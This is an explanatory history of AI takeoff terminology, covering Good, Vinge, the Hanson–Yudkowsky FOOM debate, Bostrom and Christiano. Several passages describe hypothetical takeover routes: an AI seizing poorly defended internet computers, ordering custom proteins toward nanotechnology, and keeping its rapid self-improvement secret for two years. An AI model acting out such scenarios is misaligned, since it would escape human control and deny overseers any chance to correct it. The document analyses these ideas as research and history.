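# How FOOM, hard takeoff and timelines entered AI lab and policy language

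## Where "intelligence explosion" and "hard takeoff" came from

Arguments about the future of artificial intelligence tend to focus on when very capable AI will arrive and how fast events will move after that. Estimates of the arrival date are called *timelines*. What happens next is usually called *takeoff*, meaning the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it, or to a world that such AI has transformed. These words and related terms such as "intelligence explosion", "singularity" and FOOM come from a statistician's paper of the 1960s, a novelist's essays, and a few mailing lists and blogs with a small readership. By 2026 the words or their successors were appearing in AI companies' safety policies, forecasting questions, testimony to the US Congress and diplomatic statements, and several had changed meaning.

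Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, though every author defines it a little differently. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. People who agree on when AGI will arrive can still disagree about how long the step to superintelligence will take. Someone who expects AGI in three years, followed by a gradual climb to superintelligence over decades, would want quite different preparations from someone who expects AGI in fifty years and superintelligence the same week.

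### Good's argument

The idea of a self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence is older than any of the words for its speed. The British statistician I. J. Good gave it a name. The reasoning of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, is short enough to set out in full:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
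2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can. If people designed the first one (Good leaves this premise unstated), it could improve on its own design.
4. Its successor would be a better designer still, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind.

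Good therefore concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The four steps of Good's argument include no estimate of how long each round of redesign takes or how much it gains, and if every gain is much smaller than the one before, progress levels off. The argument also starts with a machine already far above human level, so it gives no estimate of how long it would take to get there. Good did separately judge it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. That timeline proved wrong, but the explosion argument didn't depend on it.

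Good described a succession of improving machines. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, using principles he did not try to guess. The idea of a single program rewriting itself came later, and the meaning of "recursive self-improvement" has changed again since.

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, found that Good wrote of an "explosion" as early as 1959, and traced related ideas back to John von Neumann and Alan Turing. Von Neumann said in 1949 that above a critical size, the building of automata by other automata "can become explosive". Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". Turing's remark is about speed, so it is closer to the later idea of takeoff than anything in Good's four steps.

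### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave numerical answers to both questions. The *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* gives Vinge's 1983 article in the magazine *Omni* as its earliest citation for "singularity" in this sense. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge's essay for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, stated the idea more fully. Vinge expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the past thirty years, Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

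Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could come from AI, but also from large computer networks that "wake up", human-computer interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, or biological improvement of the brain. His reasoning about speed applied to all of these routes. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can run what-ifs in their heads. Minds that ran such simulations much faster still would outpace humans by a comparable margin. Vinge thought the runaway would probably be quicker than any earlier technical revolution, and asked what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after it began.

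According to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, von Neumann had already used the word "singularity" in the 1950s for the point to which ever-accelerating progress seemed to be leading. Vinge used it more narrowly, with superhuman intelligence as the essential feature. He also used it to mark a limit on foresight. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, according to Elon University's record, he explained that the event deserves the name because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

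In Bostrom, Hanson, More and colleagues (1998), *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three ideas that the word "singularity" had combined: Verticality (change becomes extremely steep), Superintelligence and Unpredictability. He asked whether, if the first two came true and the third did not, there would have been no singularity or one whose nature Vinge had mistaken. Bostrom called this question purely verbal but worth settling so that people would stop talking past one another, though it remained unsettled.

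### September 1998

The Extropians mailing list opened in 1991 for people who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. Its subscribers had long exchanged predictions of when future technologies would arrive. In October 1997 Hal Finney complained there that people put their wonders safely twenty to thirty years off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager with plans to build a superhuman AI, replied in *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario* (1997), "2008? How safe is that?" He and Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, also argued on the list about the speed of takeoff. They did not settle the question there, and their argument lasted more than a decade.

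Hanson tried to organise a discussion of Vinge's claims in September 1998, and Vinge replied through him. *Singularity: Vinge responds* (Vinge, 1998) sorted the possible futures "for planning purposes" into three groups: the singularity does not happen or nobody can recognise it, there is a hard takeoff, or there is a soft takeoff. Vinge gave no durations and stressed that many different mechanisms could lead to each outcome. He saw a "high possibility of a hard takeoff" with AI, and thought that amplifying human intelligence might be slow to develop and then explosive. He expected that a gradual merging of people and machines into one global organism, an idea he knew from Gregory Stock's book *Metaman*, would probably be "gentle".

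Vinge then ranked the outcomes, though he called it foolish to bet. He thought the most probable was a "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution", meaning intelligence spread over many small communicating processes. Second was no singularity, because programmers never learn to manage complexity. Intelligence amplification and Metaman tied for third. In the 1993 essay, Vinge had already imagined networked chips in everyday objects, so that "our artifacts as a whole" might seem to have suddenly wakened. A few days after the ranking, he added that the notion of a persistent individual becomes strange in such distributed systems.

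In the earliest ranking that uses the term, the favourite hard takeoff scenario is about as far from a lone machine in a laboratory as the idea allows. "Hard" described the takeoff's speed, so anyone who cites this message as a forecast that one AI will outpace everyone else is reading a later meaning into it.

It is the earliest use of "hard takeoff" yet found, though perhaps not the first. Hanson's contribution to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, which was apparently already being discussed on 7 September, contrasts Vinge's view with a "soft take-off" lasting "about a century". Hanson put both phrases in quotation marks, as he did with other words of Vinge's, so Vinge may well have used them earlier. On 12 September Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, wrote that enhancing human intelligence had "a relatively long takeoff time". Older posts might show which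 use came first, but Muehlhauser reports that the subscribers had agreed to keep the list's early years private.

Much of the argument on the list was about how fast. The best-known case for explosive growth came from an essay of Yudkowsky's, which Hanson quoted in Finney, Hanson, Vinge and colleagues (1998), *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*. Suppose researchers double computer speed every two years, and then computers of human ability take over the research. The first doubling takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The total is

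2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

after which computing power is, on paper, infinite.

Hanson objected to the assumption that doubling times shrink in proportion to the thinking applied. He believed that the number of people working on computer hardware had grown over half a century without the doubling time shrinking to match, and he asked the list whether anyone had figures. He also thought that designers use up the easy improvements first, so smarter engineers face harder tasks. Yudkowsky readily gave up the calculation, calling it an illustration of positive feedback and not a plausible scenario, but he kept the conclusion. He thought that with enough computing power and a Manhattan Project behind him, he could have a transhuman AI running within five years, and that the singularity would follow "somewhere between one hour and one year later". The first estimate is a timeline and the second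 is a takeoff speed, and both rest on his confidence in his own abilities. Hanson's objection is better reasoned, because it at least depends on a quantity that somebody could measure.

Max More, another contributor to the *Comments*, saw no reason why human-level AI should quickly make itself much smarter, since human cognitive scientists have human-level intelligence and have not managed it. He also thought that even a sudden superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people before it changed much, so he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". "Takeoff" has since been used for both a fast rise in one system's ability and a fast change in the world, although these are different events. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, took "explosive growth" to mean very rapid growth of the world economy, while Yudkowsky was talking about minds.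 Later authors gave fast and slow takeoff explicit units, but differed in much the same way over which kind of change they meant.

Vinge's message exasperated Hanson, who had wanted a definite thesis to attack. Hanson complained in the *15 Selected posts* that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come with superhumans, and that Vinge's dramatic views on "how soon this will happen and how fast those changes will come afterward" were not part of the concept. This was a fair complaint about "singularity", and it clearly separates timelines (how soon) from takeoff (how fast).

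### A mind takes off

Yudkowsky soon had his own list and his own organisation, the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute dates from July 2000, according to his *The Plan to Singularity* (2000). Its first long technical work, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), proposed a design for an AI that would stay benevolent as it grew more intelligent. The glossary defines "hard takeoff" as the scenario in which a mind goes from prehuman or human-equivalent intelligence to strong transhumanity or superintelligence in days or hours.

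This already ties the term to a single mind. It links the term to self-improvement less directly, through a cross-reference to "seed AI", an AI designed to understand and recursively improve itself. The link is clear enough in a sample sentence elsewhere in the glossary: "The first AI to undergo a hard takeoff had better be a Friendly AI." In Yudkowsky's sentence an AI undergoes the takeoff, whereas Vinge had written "We have a hard takeoff", where "we" meant all of humanity.

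The change affects what one can infer from a hard takeoff. If a takeoff happens to one AI, that AI's goals may decide the outcome, so it makes sense to work on them beforehand. Yudkowsky proposed, for instance, a "controlled ascent" feature that saves the program and halts it when its rate of self-improvement suddenly jumps. This reasoning does not apply to Vinge's favourite case, in which a world of small networked devices wakes up together. That world has no single goal system to design and no obvious program to halt, and it would not qualify as a hard takeoff under the glossary's definition unless one counts the whole network as a mind. An argument that a hard takeoff in Vinge's sense is likely therefore does not support the claim that one AI's goals will settle the future.

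Both usages continued. On SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky had started for people no longer shocked by such ideas, *Paths to the Singularity* (2002) still listed several technologies that might each bring about the singularity. In 2004 Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, used "hard takeoff" for a singularity driven by some "rapidly self-improving process". He was commenting on Templeton's *We need a better word than "Singularity"* (2004), and joked that people would one day look back on "the period of 75.8 hours in 2018 when things changed".

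Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, defined a soft takeoff as a transition that takes years, with start and end points that people might still dispute, and a hard takeoff as one that takes perhaps less than 100 hours "and without obvious precursors". "Soft" now meant a much shorter period, if it ever meant a century, and "hard" now also required surprise. Neither definition covers a transition of eight months. Vinge's example of a hard takeoff was Greg Bear's "Blood Music", a story about engineered cells that become intelligent, so the term still did not require a computer. Vinge did not limit the singularity to computers either. When the interviewer in 3:AM's *Time Will Tell* later spoke of computers becoming smarter than people, he answered that pure machine scenarios were only one or two of the possibilities.

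In the talk, Vinge also used the distinction between soft and hard takeoffs to give advice. He thought a soft takeoff left room for hope, whereas a hard one would resemble a natural disaster and might make any planning useless. He considered bans on research futile and recommended amplifying human intelligence so that researchers could keep up as the runaway approached. His friend Mike Gannis objected that humans carry violent tendencies from millions of years of evolution, and that machines built from scratch might be less destructive. Vinge accepted the point and suggested keeping the research public and its benefits widespread.

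In March 2008 the internet entrepreneur Brad Templeton, who had disliked the word "singularity" for years, suggested replacing it with "The Takeoff" in *Better word than "singularity"* (Templeton, 2008). He argued that readers with mathematical training expect a singularity to be a discontinuity or a run to infinity, and that the word means nothing to other readers. "Takeoff" suggests leaving the ground with sudden acceleration, and students of the subject already spoke of hard and soft takeoffs. Some commenters found the term bland. Specialists have since largely made the change he wanted. An explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What are the differences between a singularity, an intelligence explosion...*, notes that AI alignment researchers no longer use "singularity" much, and it defines a hard takeoff.

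By then the conversation had moved to the web. Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote for Overcoming Bias, a blog about human reasoning that opened in 2006. In 2009, Yudkowsky's posts there became the core of LessWrong, a community site on the same themes. The two had used Overcoming Bias in late 2008 to resume their argument from the Extropians list, this time over Yudkowsky's term FOOM.

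## What FOOM claimed in the 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

FOOM is a comic-strip sound effect for something that goes up all at once, not an acronym, and Yudkowsky's slogan was "AI go FOOM". Some later explainers have mistaken the capitals for initials and invented an expansion. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts of November and December 2008, selected comments, an earlier exchange from that June and several sequels.

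Yudkowsky defined the claim on 1 December, in the post "Recursive Self-Improvement". He thought that at some point in the development of AI there would probably be a "fast, local increase in capability", meaning one that took weeks or hours rather than years or decades and happened inside one system. FOOM meant that this system would become far smarter than anything else around and could quickly produce advances that would take humans decades. He thought these would probably include molecular nanotechnology, which the AI might start on by ordering custom proteins over the internet.

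Taken literally, the word described only the size of the gain, and the two adjectives in front of it added speed and locality. The rest of the post described the mechanism, recursive self-improvement, which meant an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms. Suppose someone asks an AI to find a better way to store and retrieve memories than the one it uses itself. If it finds one, it can install it and approach the next problem with a better memory. Some people had told Yudkowsky that humanity already improves itself in this sense, by inventing agriculture or science. He answered that those inventions leave the brain's circuitry alone, and that he wanted a term narrow enough to mark the difference. People have since come to use the term more broadly than he wanted.

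Yudkowsky soon loosened the claim about speed. On 1 December, he had used "fast" in a sense that excluded years. On 11 December, in "What I Think, If Not Why", he listed his positions without defending them. He still thought a FOOM would probably look fast to a human if it happened at all, but he added that one lasting two years would "still carry the weight of the argument". Hanson remarked that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that they were still talking about a local foom, and that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. Speed was the easiest of the four claims for him to relax, and he kept the claim that a FOOM would be local.

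They never agreed on the size of the gain, partly because they measured it differently. Hanson thought Yudkowsky's scenario required an AI to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky said this did not sound right. He imagined some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology, and more after that. Hanson was counting total capacity to get things done, something like economic output. He rounded the number of humans to ten billion, so on his measure anything able to take over the world needed roughly ten orders of magnitude more capacity than one person. Yudkowsky seems to have been counting improvement in the AI's thinking, which could be enormous before the AI had produced anything.

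### "Flat or FOOM"

Hanson had become impatient for a definite argument, as he had with Vinge ten years before, and on 10 November he wrote one out for Yudkowsky in "AI Go Foom". It went roughly as follows:

1. A machine can rewrite all of its code and redesign its hardware, while people mostly change themselves by thinking new thoughts. Other things being equal, the machine has the advantage in improving itself.
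2. A mind without fixed limits that concentrates on improving itself can probably go on indefinitely, slowly at first and faster as it gets smarter.
3. Whatever its starting handicap, the system with the faster growth rate eventually wins. If its advantage is large enough, a single computer could go within days from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world.

The last step depends almost entirely on the words "large enough". A faster grower eventually overtakes a slower one, but this could take a week or a thousand years. The conclusion also refers to a single computer, without any argument for why there should be only one.

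In a reply he admitted to writing in a hurry, Yudkowsky instead treated both evolution and human thought as optimisation, meaning a search that finds good designs among a vast number of bad ones. In the past, whatever did the searching hardly changed. Evolution built brains, and brains built technology, but technology did not rebuild brains. He said that if one fits curves to that history and then supposes an AI that puts much of its output into improving its own search, the resulting curve is either flat, below a certain threshold, or FOOM, above it.

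Yudkowsky thought a program could modify itself without taking off. For example, an optimising compiler, which makes other programs run faster, can process its own source code. It then runs faster but produces the same output as before, so a second pass gains nothing. He expected most AIs to stall in much the same way.

### The mathematics of "Hard Takeoff"

Yudkowsky tried to put the difference into equations in "Hard Takeoff", on 2 December, and in the posts on either side of it. Let *y* be the level that some process has reached and *t* the time. If something outside the process pushes it along at a constant rate *m*, then

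y = mt.

His example was a bond whose owner spends the interest. At $10 a year, the bond has paid out $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, the rate of gain depends on how much has already accumulated:

dy/dt = my, which gives y = e^(mt) for a process that starts at 1.

This is compound interest. With *m* at 0.1 per year, the total doubles about every seven years, whether it is going from 1 to 2 or from 1,000 to 2,000, so growth never suddenly takes off. The same is true at *m* = 10, where the total doubles every 25 days from the start.

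A sudden jump requires the further assumption that the growth *rate* also rises with the level reached. The simplest case is dy/dt = my², the same form as an example Yudkowsky gave in a comment. The table compares the three processes, each starting at 1 with *m* = 0.1.

| Years | Constant effort: dy/dt = 0.1 | Reinvestment: dy/dt = 0.1y | Rising growth rate: dy/dt = 0.1y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
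| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1,000 |

The last two columns are hard to tell apart for the first five years. The process in the last column reaches ten times its starting level at year nine, 100 times eleven months later, and 1,000 times about a month after that. Mathematically, it becomes infinite at year ten.

Yudkowsky's own version, in "Sustained Strong Recursion", is steeper still. He imagined chip designers who live as software on the chips they design, restating the old calculation from the Extropians list in new notation. The equation becomes dy/dt = e^y, where *y* is the time the designers have experienced, and its solution also reaches infinity in finite time. Yudkowsky said again that the model was unrealistic and that physical limits would intervene. He did not believe that any mathematics could predict the course of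 a hard takeoff numerically.

Yudkowsky believed that a gradual takeoff was unlikely because it would need "an exactly right law of diminishing returns". The equations support this only in part. Suppose that dy/dt = 0.1y^p, with *t* in years and *y* starting at 1. Growth is exactly exponential only if *p* is exactly 1. Above 1 it eventually explodes, and below 1 its percentage rate declines. But with *p* at 1.01 the explosion takes a thousand years to arrive. After a century, processes with *p* at 0.99, 1 and 1.01 have grown about 14,000-fold, 22,000-fold and 38,000-fold, and an observer would probably call all of them exponential. A takeoff in weeks or hours therefore requires feedback well above the threshold, not just slightly above it.

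Yudkowsky based his claim about speed more on the difference between human and computer time. A two-gigahertz processor performs about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^19 in a century, and he considered the range between them a narrow window for a takeoff. He thought most processes would be far too slow for humans to notice or far too fast for them to follow. This is plausible for an AI that does all the work itself, but less so for the early stages, when human programmers are still making the improvements and waiting for the results.

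A sudden increase in *m* can also cause a jump without changing the form of the equation. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI running on a thousand processors expects its planned improvements to take fifty years. It then takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet, and its prospects change within minutes. He compared this to a pile of uranium, where the reaction dies out if each neutron leads to an average of 0.9994 more but grows if the average is 1.0006, although the physics is the same. He also thought that progress might jump when an AI became able to do AI theory as well as human researchers. Not all of these triggers have to occur, and he regarded self-rewriting as the most important of several reasons to expect a hard takeoff.

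Hanson was unimpressed by the survey of possible curves. In "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans" he imagined a company telling investors that it had studied many models of demand, that almost all were either slow or explosive, and that even a 0.1 per cent chance of an explosive one made the company a superb investment. He objected that very few million-dollar investments ever return billions, however many models imply that they could. He also pointed out that ordinary economies are full of loops in which one kind of growth helps another. More people produce more inventions, and cheaper transport allows more specialised industries, which improve transport. These loops usually produce only exponential growth, because other factors slow the growth.

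Yudkowsky proposed to tell strong feedback from weak by asking how much sooner Intel's next generation of chips would arrive if its engineers had sealed computers from ten years in the future. He guessed that a doubling would take seventeen months instead of eighteen, so he considered Intel's use of its own chips weak feedback. By contrast, designers who ran on the chips would work sixty-four times faster on chips six doublings ahead. Hanson asked where the line fell in a less tidy case, but he got no number. He also noted that a chip expert, Jed Harris, seemed to disagree with Yudkowsky about Intel. Still, the test makes "recursive" a matter of degree that someone could in principle measure.

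### Hanson's case against it

Hanson expected the rate of growth to change, based on the long-run record of the economy, which he read as a series of steady exponential modes with rare, abrupt changes between them. His *The Age of Em* puts the doubling time of the economy at about a thousand years in the farming era and about fifteen in the last few centuries. Econlib (2008) quoted his view that another such change would speed up growth by a factor of between 60 and 250, and that the world economy's doubling time would soon be between a week and a month. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear signs, and might then grow a million-fold in two more years.

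The arithmetic is a little loose, since fifteen years divided by 60 is about three months, and divided by 250 is about three weeks. Either way, Hanson was predicting faster growth than almost any other economist would, so both he and Yudkowsky expected rapid change.

Yudkowsky objected that this method gives the same answer whatever the next big invention is. He thought a doubling time of one month was far too slow for an AI that redesigns itself and far too fast for a series of drugs that each add five IQ points. Hanson answered that his estimate was an average over what might come next, and that he had never claimed the growth rate would be the same for every invention.

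Hanson began his objection to locality with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to improve a set of tools that improve one another, keeping the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team publicly demonstrated a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought this was as good a start as anyone could want, yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. He concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a community of builders and users.

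Yudkowsky found the comparison between Engelbart and a self-improving AI bewildering. He argued that Engelbart's inventions made Engelbart only slightly better at inventing, because he still had the same brain.

Both men used earlier transitions as evidence about how far a leader can get ahead. Humans displaced other primates almost completely, which Hanson attributed to the difficulty of passing innovations between species. Farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their neighbours could copy them. Since information now leaks more easily than ever, he expected the next transition to resemble those to farming and industry. Yudkowsky replied in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" that AI programs are more like separate species. Two programs with different designs cannot exchange what they have learned, and even two copies of one program will store the concept of an apple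 differently if each forms it separately. An AI can improve its own code much more easily than it can sell the improvement to an AI with different code. He concluded that improvements, and the further gains built on them, would stay where they were made.

This was a fair description of AI research in 2008, and Yudkowsky invited anyone who expected that to change to make the case. But his argument covers only AIs exchanging parts of their minds. The leaks Hanson described also included staff, published ideas and shared standards, which can spread an invention without any direct trade between programs.

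Hanson and Yudkowsky's underlying disagreement was about method. Hanson thought people should test new concepts on nearby cases, where data are plentiful, before applying them to the distant future. He relied on growth economics because hundreds of researchers had spent decades checking its ideas against evidence, whereas "optimisation" was Yudkowsky's own concept and nobody had checked it. Hanson tried to test it himself by reasoning that if changes to the search process drive history, then sex, cells, writing and science should coincide with the largest accelerations. He found that the fossil record did not strongly support this, and he thought writing had resulted from farming rather than caused it. Yudkowsky said he had not meant to predict anything so specific.

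Yudkowsky reasonably replied that the same past can fit several stories, and that a concept that has passed a test in one field may be a poor guide in another. During the debate he read a paper Hanson had written on economic growth with machine intelligence, which used standard economics. In Hanson's model, machine workers became cheaper over time, but Yudkowsky found nothing about workers who think faster than humans, which was the case they were arguing about. Hanson replied that a simple model should have one quantity for all labour, covering speed as well as numbers and training. Neither had a model that had been tested on minds improving minds, and there were no data to test one on.

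### Very fast growth without a single winner

Hanson's "Emulations Go Foom", of 22 November, separates speed from locality most clearly. He considered a future in which the first human-level machines are emulations, software copies of particular human brains. He expected dozens of groups to try to build one once an attempt with a one per cent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The winner, perhaps a year ahead, would spend that time making its emulations cheaper, and would start selling them as soon as they cost much less than human professionals. Emulations would then speed up research and soon the whole economy, which would settle into a faster rate of growth. The leader might become extraordinarily rich, and a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but Hanson could not see how anyone would take over.

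Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, thought this underrated the first group to succeed. That group could copy a few loyal experts a million times, and the copies would at first have exactly the same aims. They could also work on improving emulation. In Shulman's model, knowledge grows at a rate of *h* × *e*, where *h* is the amount of hardware and *e* is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Knowledge in turn raises *e*. With little hardware, diminishing returns may cancel out the gains, but a group with a large share of the world's computers gets explosive growth.

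Hanson called part of this a basic economic confusion. He argued that anyone who uses an emulation for research gives up the money they could have made by renting it out, so making emulations cheaply brings profits but no special advantage in research. Shulman answered that a group that sold the technology would also lose control of it, so it had good reason to wait. The disagreement depends on whether the leader can afford to keep its product off the market while improving it, which Hanson's point about opportunity cost does not settle.

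Yudkowsky regarded emulations as people in silicon. He thought a world full of them would be "just more of the same but faster", and not by itself an intelligence explosion. But he also thought anyone who could make emulations a thousand times more efficient without driving them mad would know enough to make them smarter.

The meaning of "FOOM" shifted slightly in the comments under this post. Yudkowsky joked that "Any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity." Hanson agreed, and inferred that the great majority of fooms may be slow and need no special care about the machines' goals. His title also applied the word to an entire economy, and Yudkowsky likewise called Hanson's scenario a "collective FOOM", although he thought it would not happen. Within weeks of the word becoming the subject of a public debate, both sides were using it for events that lacked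 one of its defining features.

### After 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011. Much of the argument was about whether a mind's power comes from its architecture (its basic design) or its content (the many things it knows and can do). Hanson compared a mind to New York, which he said is valuable because of everything in it, and argued that a better street plan in the desert would attract few people. Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees have nearly the same brain architecture as humans and know things that humans don't, yet have no science. He guessed that AI was about ten major insights away. Hanson agreed that machines might make the economy grow much faster, but only if the whole world shared and exchanged them. He did not accept that one computer in a basement could outrun everyone else's. Yudkowsky replied that whether such a speed-up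 is possible and whether one basement project would get it first are separate questions.

LessWrong's overview page, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, also lists a 2014 post by Hanson. Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in October 2017, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed earlier Go programs after learning only from games against itself. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for the importance of architecture, since the program had done without centuries of human Go knowledge. Hanson thought that success at one game was weak evidence of how many different abilities a general mind needs.

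### Which claims can stand alone

Hanson's later work describes very rapid economic growth that doesn't require any single mind to rewrite itself. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he expects an economy of emulations to double at least every month, which would make it thousands to perhaps billions of times bigger than the human economy within two years. Many competing clans of emulations would share in that growth.

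A takeoff can be local without being very fast, as Yudkowsky's two-year FOOM shows, provided that the leader can keep its methods secret for long enough. But the claims about locality and speed are not fully independent, because the leader's advantage depends on how long the climb takes compared with its head start. Hanson accepted that the leading emulation project could be up to a year ahead. A lead of that size would be decisive if an AI needed only a week to become overwhelmingly powerful, but would hardly matter if the climb took twenty years.

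An AI can make a large gain without rewriting itself. Humans pulled far ahead of chimpanzees without redesigning their own brains, and an AI that took over the internet would gain mostly from extra hardware. Self-rewriting also does not guarantee a large gain, since an optimising compiler improves itself once and then stops.

These distinctions matter because Yudkowsky used FOOM to argue that people must get the goals of the first such AI right before they switch it on. That conclusion depends on the takeoff being local and the gain being very large. If the whole economy takes off together, no single AI's goals decide the outcome, however fast it happens. The warning that humans may have no time to react depends on speed, and is much weaker if the process takes two years and everyone can see it happening. The mechanism alone, that AI will help to improve AI, implies some positive feedback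 but not how strong it is. If *m* is unspecified, dy/dt = my fits an AI that doubles its abilities every week as well as one that takes a century to do so.

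## How fast and slow takeoff were given units

In 2005 Vinge described a hard takeoff as lasting less than 100 hours, while Yudkowsky said in 2008 that a FOOM lasting two years would still support his argument. Later authors tried to define "fast" and "slow" more precisely with numbers. Some used the time an AI takes to get from one level of ability to another, and others used the growth rate of the world economy. The same events can be fast by one definition and slow by the other.

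### Takeoff by the clock

The LessWrong wiki defines takeoff as an AI's transition from some threshold, often human-level ability, to being superintelligent and able to control the fate of civilisation. A hard takeoff takes minutes, days or months, and a soft one takes years or decades. A takeoff might be soft because the learning algorithm is too demanding for the available hardware, or because the AI has to learn from real-world events as they happen. The wiki treats "soft" and "hard" as synonyms of "slow" and "fast", but it also describes a hard takeoff as local and as an AI going FOOM. Hanson's economy of emulations therefore fits neither term, because it doubles every month, which is too fast for a soft takeoff, but its growth is widely shared and has no single winner.

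In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defined takeoff speed by the time from roughly human-level machine intelligence to "strong superintelligence", a level far above the combined intellectual capacity of present-day humanity. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. He left locality out of these definitions. Takeoffs of six months and six years are both moderate in Bostrom's terms, but on the wiki the first is hard and the second is soft.

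Bostrom cared about the boundaries because the length of a takeoff affects what people can do during it. In a takeoff lasting decades, governments could respond and developers could test each system before building a more capable one. If it lasted only days, people could do little more than carry out plans they had already made.

To estimate which case was likely, he used a simple equation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

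Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, so when it is high, a lot of effort achieves little. In *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a guide for an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace noted that the equation is true by definition. A forecast has to come from claims about how the two quantities will change.

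If people supply a constant amount of effort and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence rises by the same amount every year. Bostrom expected this to change at the "crossover", the point beyond which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. If effort then grows in proportion to the system's intelligence while recalcitrance stays constant, growth becomes exponential, as with the reinvested interest in Yudkowsky's bond example. Falling recalcitrance would make it faster than exponential. But if recalcitrance doubles every time intelligence does, it cancels out the growth in effort, and intelligence again rises by the same amount every year.

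Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low around the human level. Researchers might find one last missing insight when everything else was ready, a new AI might quickly read the whole internet, or its owners might buy it many times more hardware. He also expected optimization power to rise, at first because a human-level AI would attract money and researchers, and later because the AI would do the work of improving itself. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

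Grace didn't think the argument held. She considered its most controversial step to be the one before crossover, which requires either that progress is already explosive or that crossover is close. She used Google to show how far away crossover might be. If Google's employees spend 0.5 per cent of their work time on searches, and the company makes search 10 per cent faster, they save 0.05 per cent of their time. The next improvement then arrives about 1.0005 times as fast, a difference nobody would notice. Google would approach crossover only if its products did a large part of all the work its employees needed done.

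A commenter on the guide asked why an AI that could learn a great deal by reading the internet would not have done so before it reached human level. Developers have since trained language models on much of the internet while the models were still far below human ability at most tasks, so an AI reaching human level would have little left to gain suddenly from reading it.

Deciding when to start counting is a problem for any definition that measures takeoff by elapsed time. An AI can be far better than people at chess and far worse at running a business, so there may be no single date on which it becomes human-level. Two people could watch the same events and disagree about when takeoff began.

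### Takeoff by the size of the economy

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a test that does not require either of Bostrom's thresholds. The paper begins by contrasting a breakthrough inside a small group with a continuous acceleration spread across the economy, but it defines takeoff speed by growth in world output alone. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise.

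The four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins. Without that condition, any economy that doubled in a year would pass, because a four-year interval containing that year would also show a doubling.

World output has been growing at about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 per cent. Christiano asked whether the economy would spend some time growing at the intermediate rate or go almost straight from 3 per cent to 100 per cent. He expected the intermediate stage because somebody can usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before anyone builds the full version. He thought AI that was merely very powerful might raise growth to 50 per cent a year, and that it would probably take years to get from there to 100 per cent.

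Elapsed time measures how long AI takes to get from one level of ability to another, while Christiano's rule concerns whether AI will already have transformed the economy by the time the most powerful systems arrive. A government might learn more from the rule than from the number of months between two laboratory milestones, because in a slow takeoff it would see an economic boom unlike any in history before the most dangerous period.

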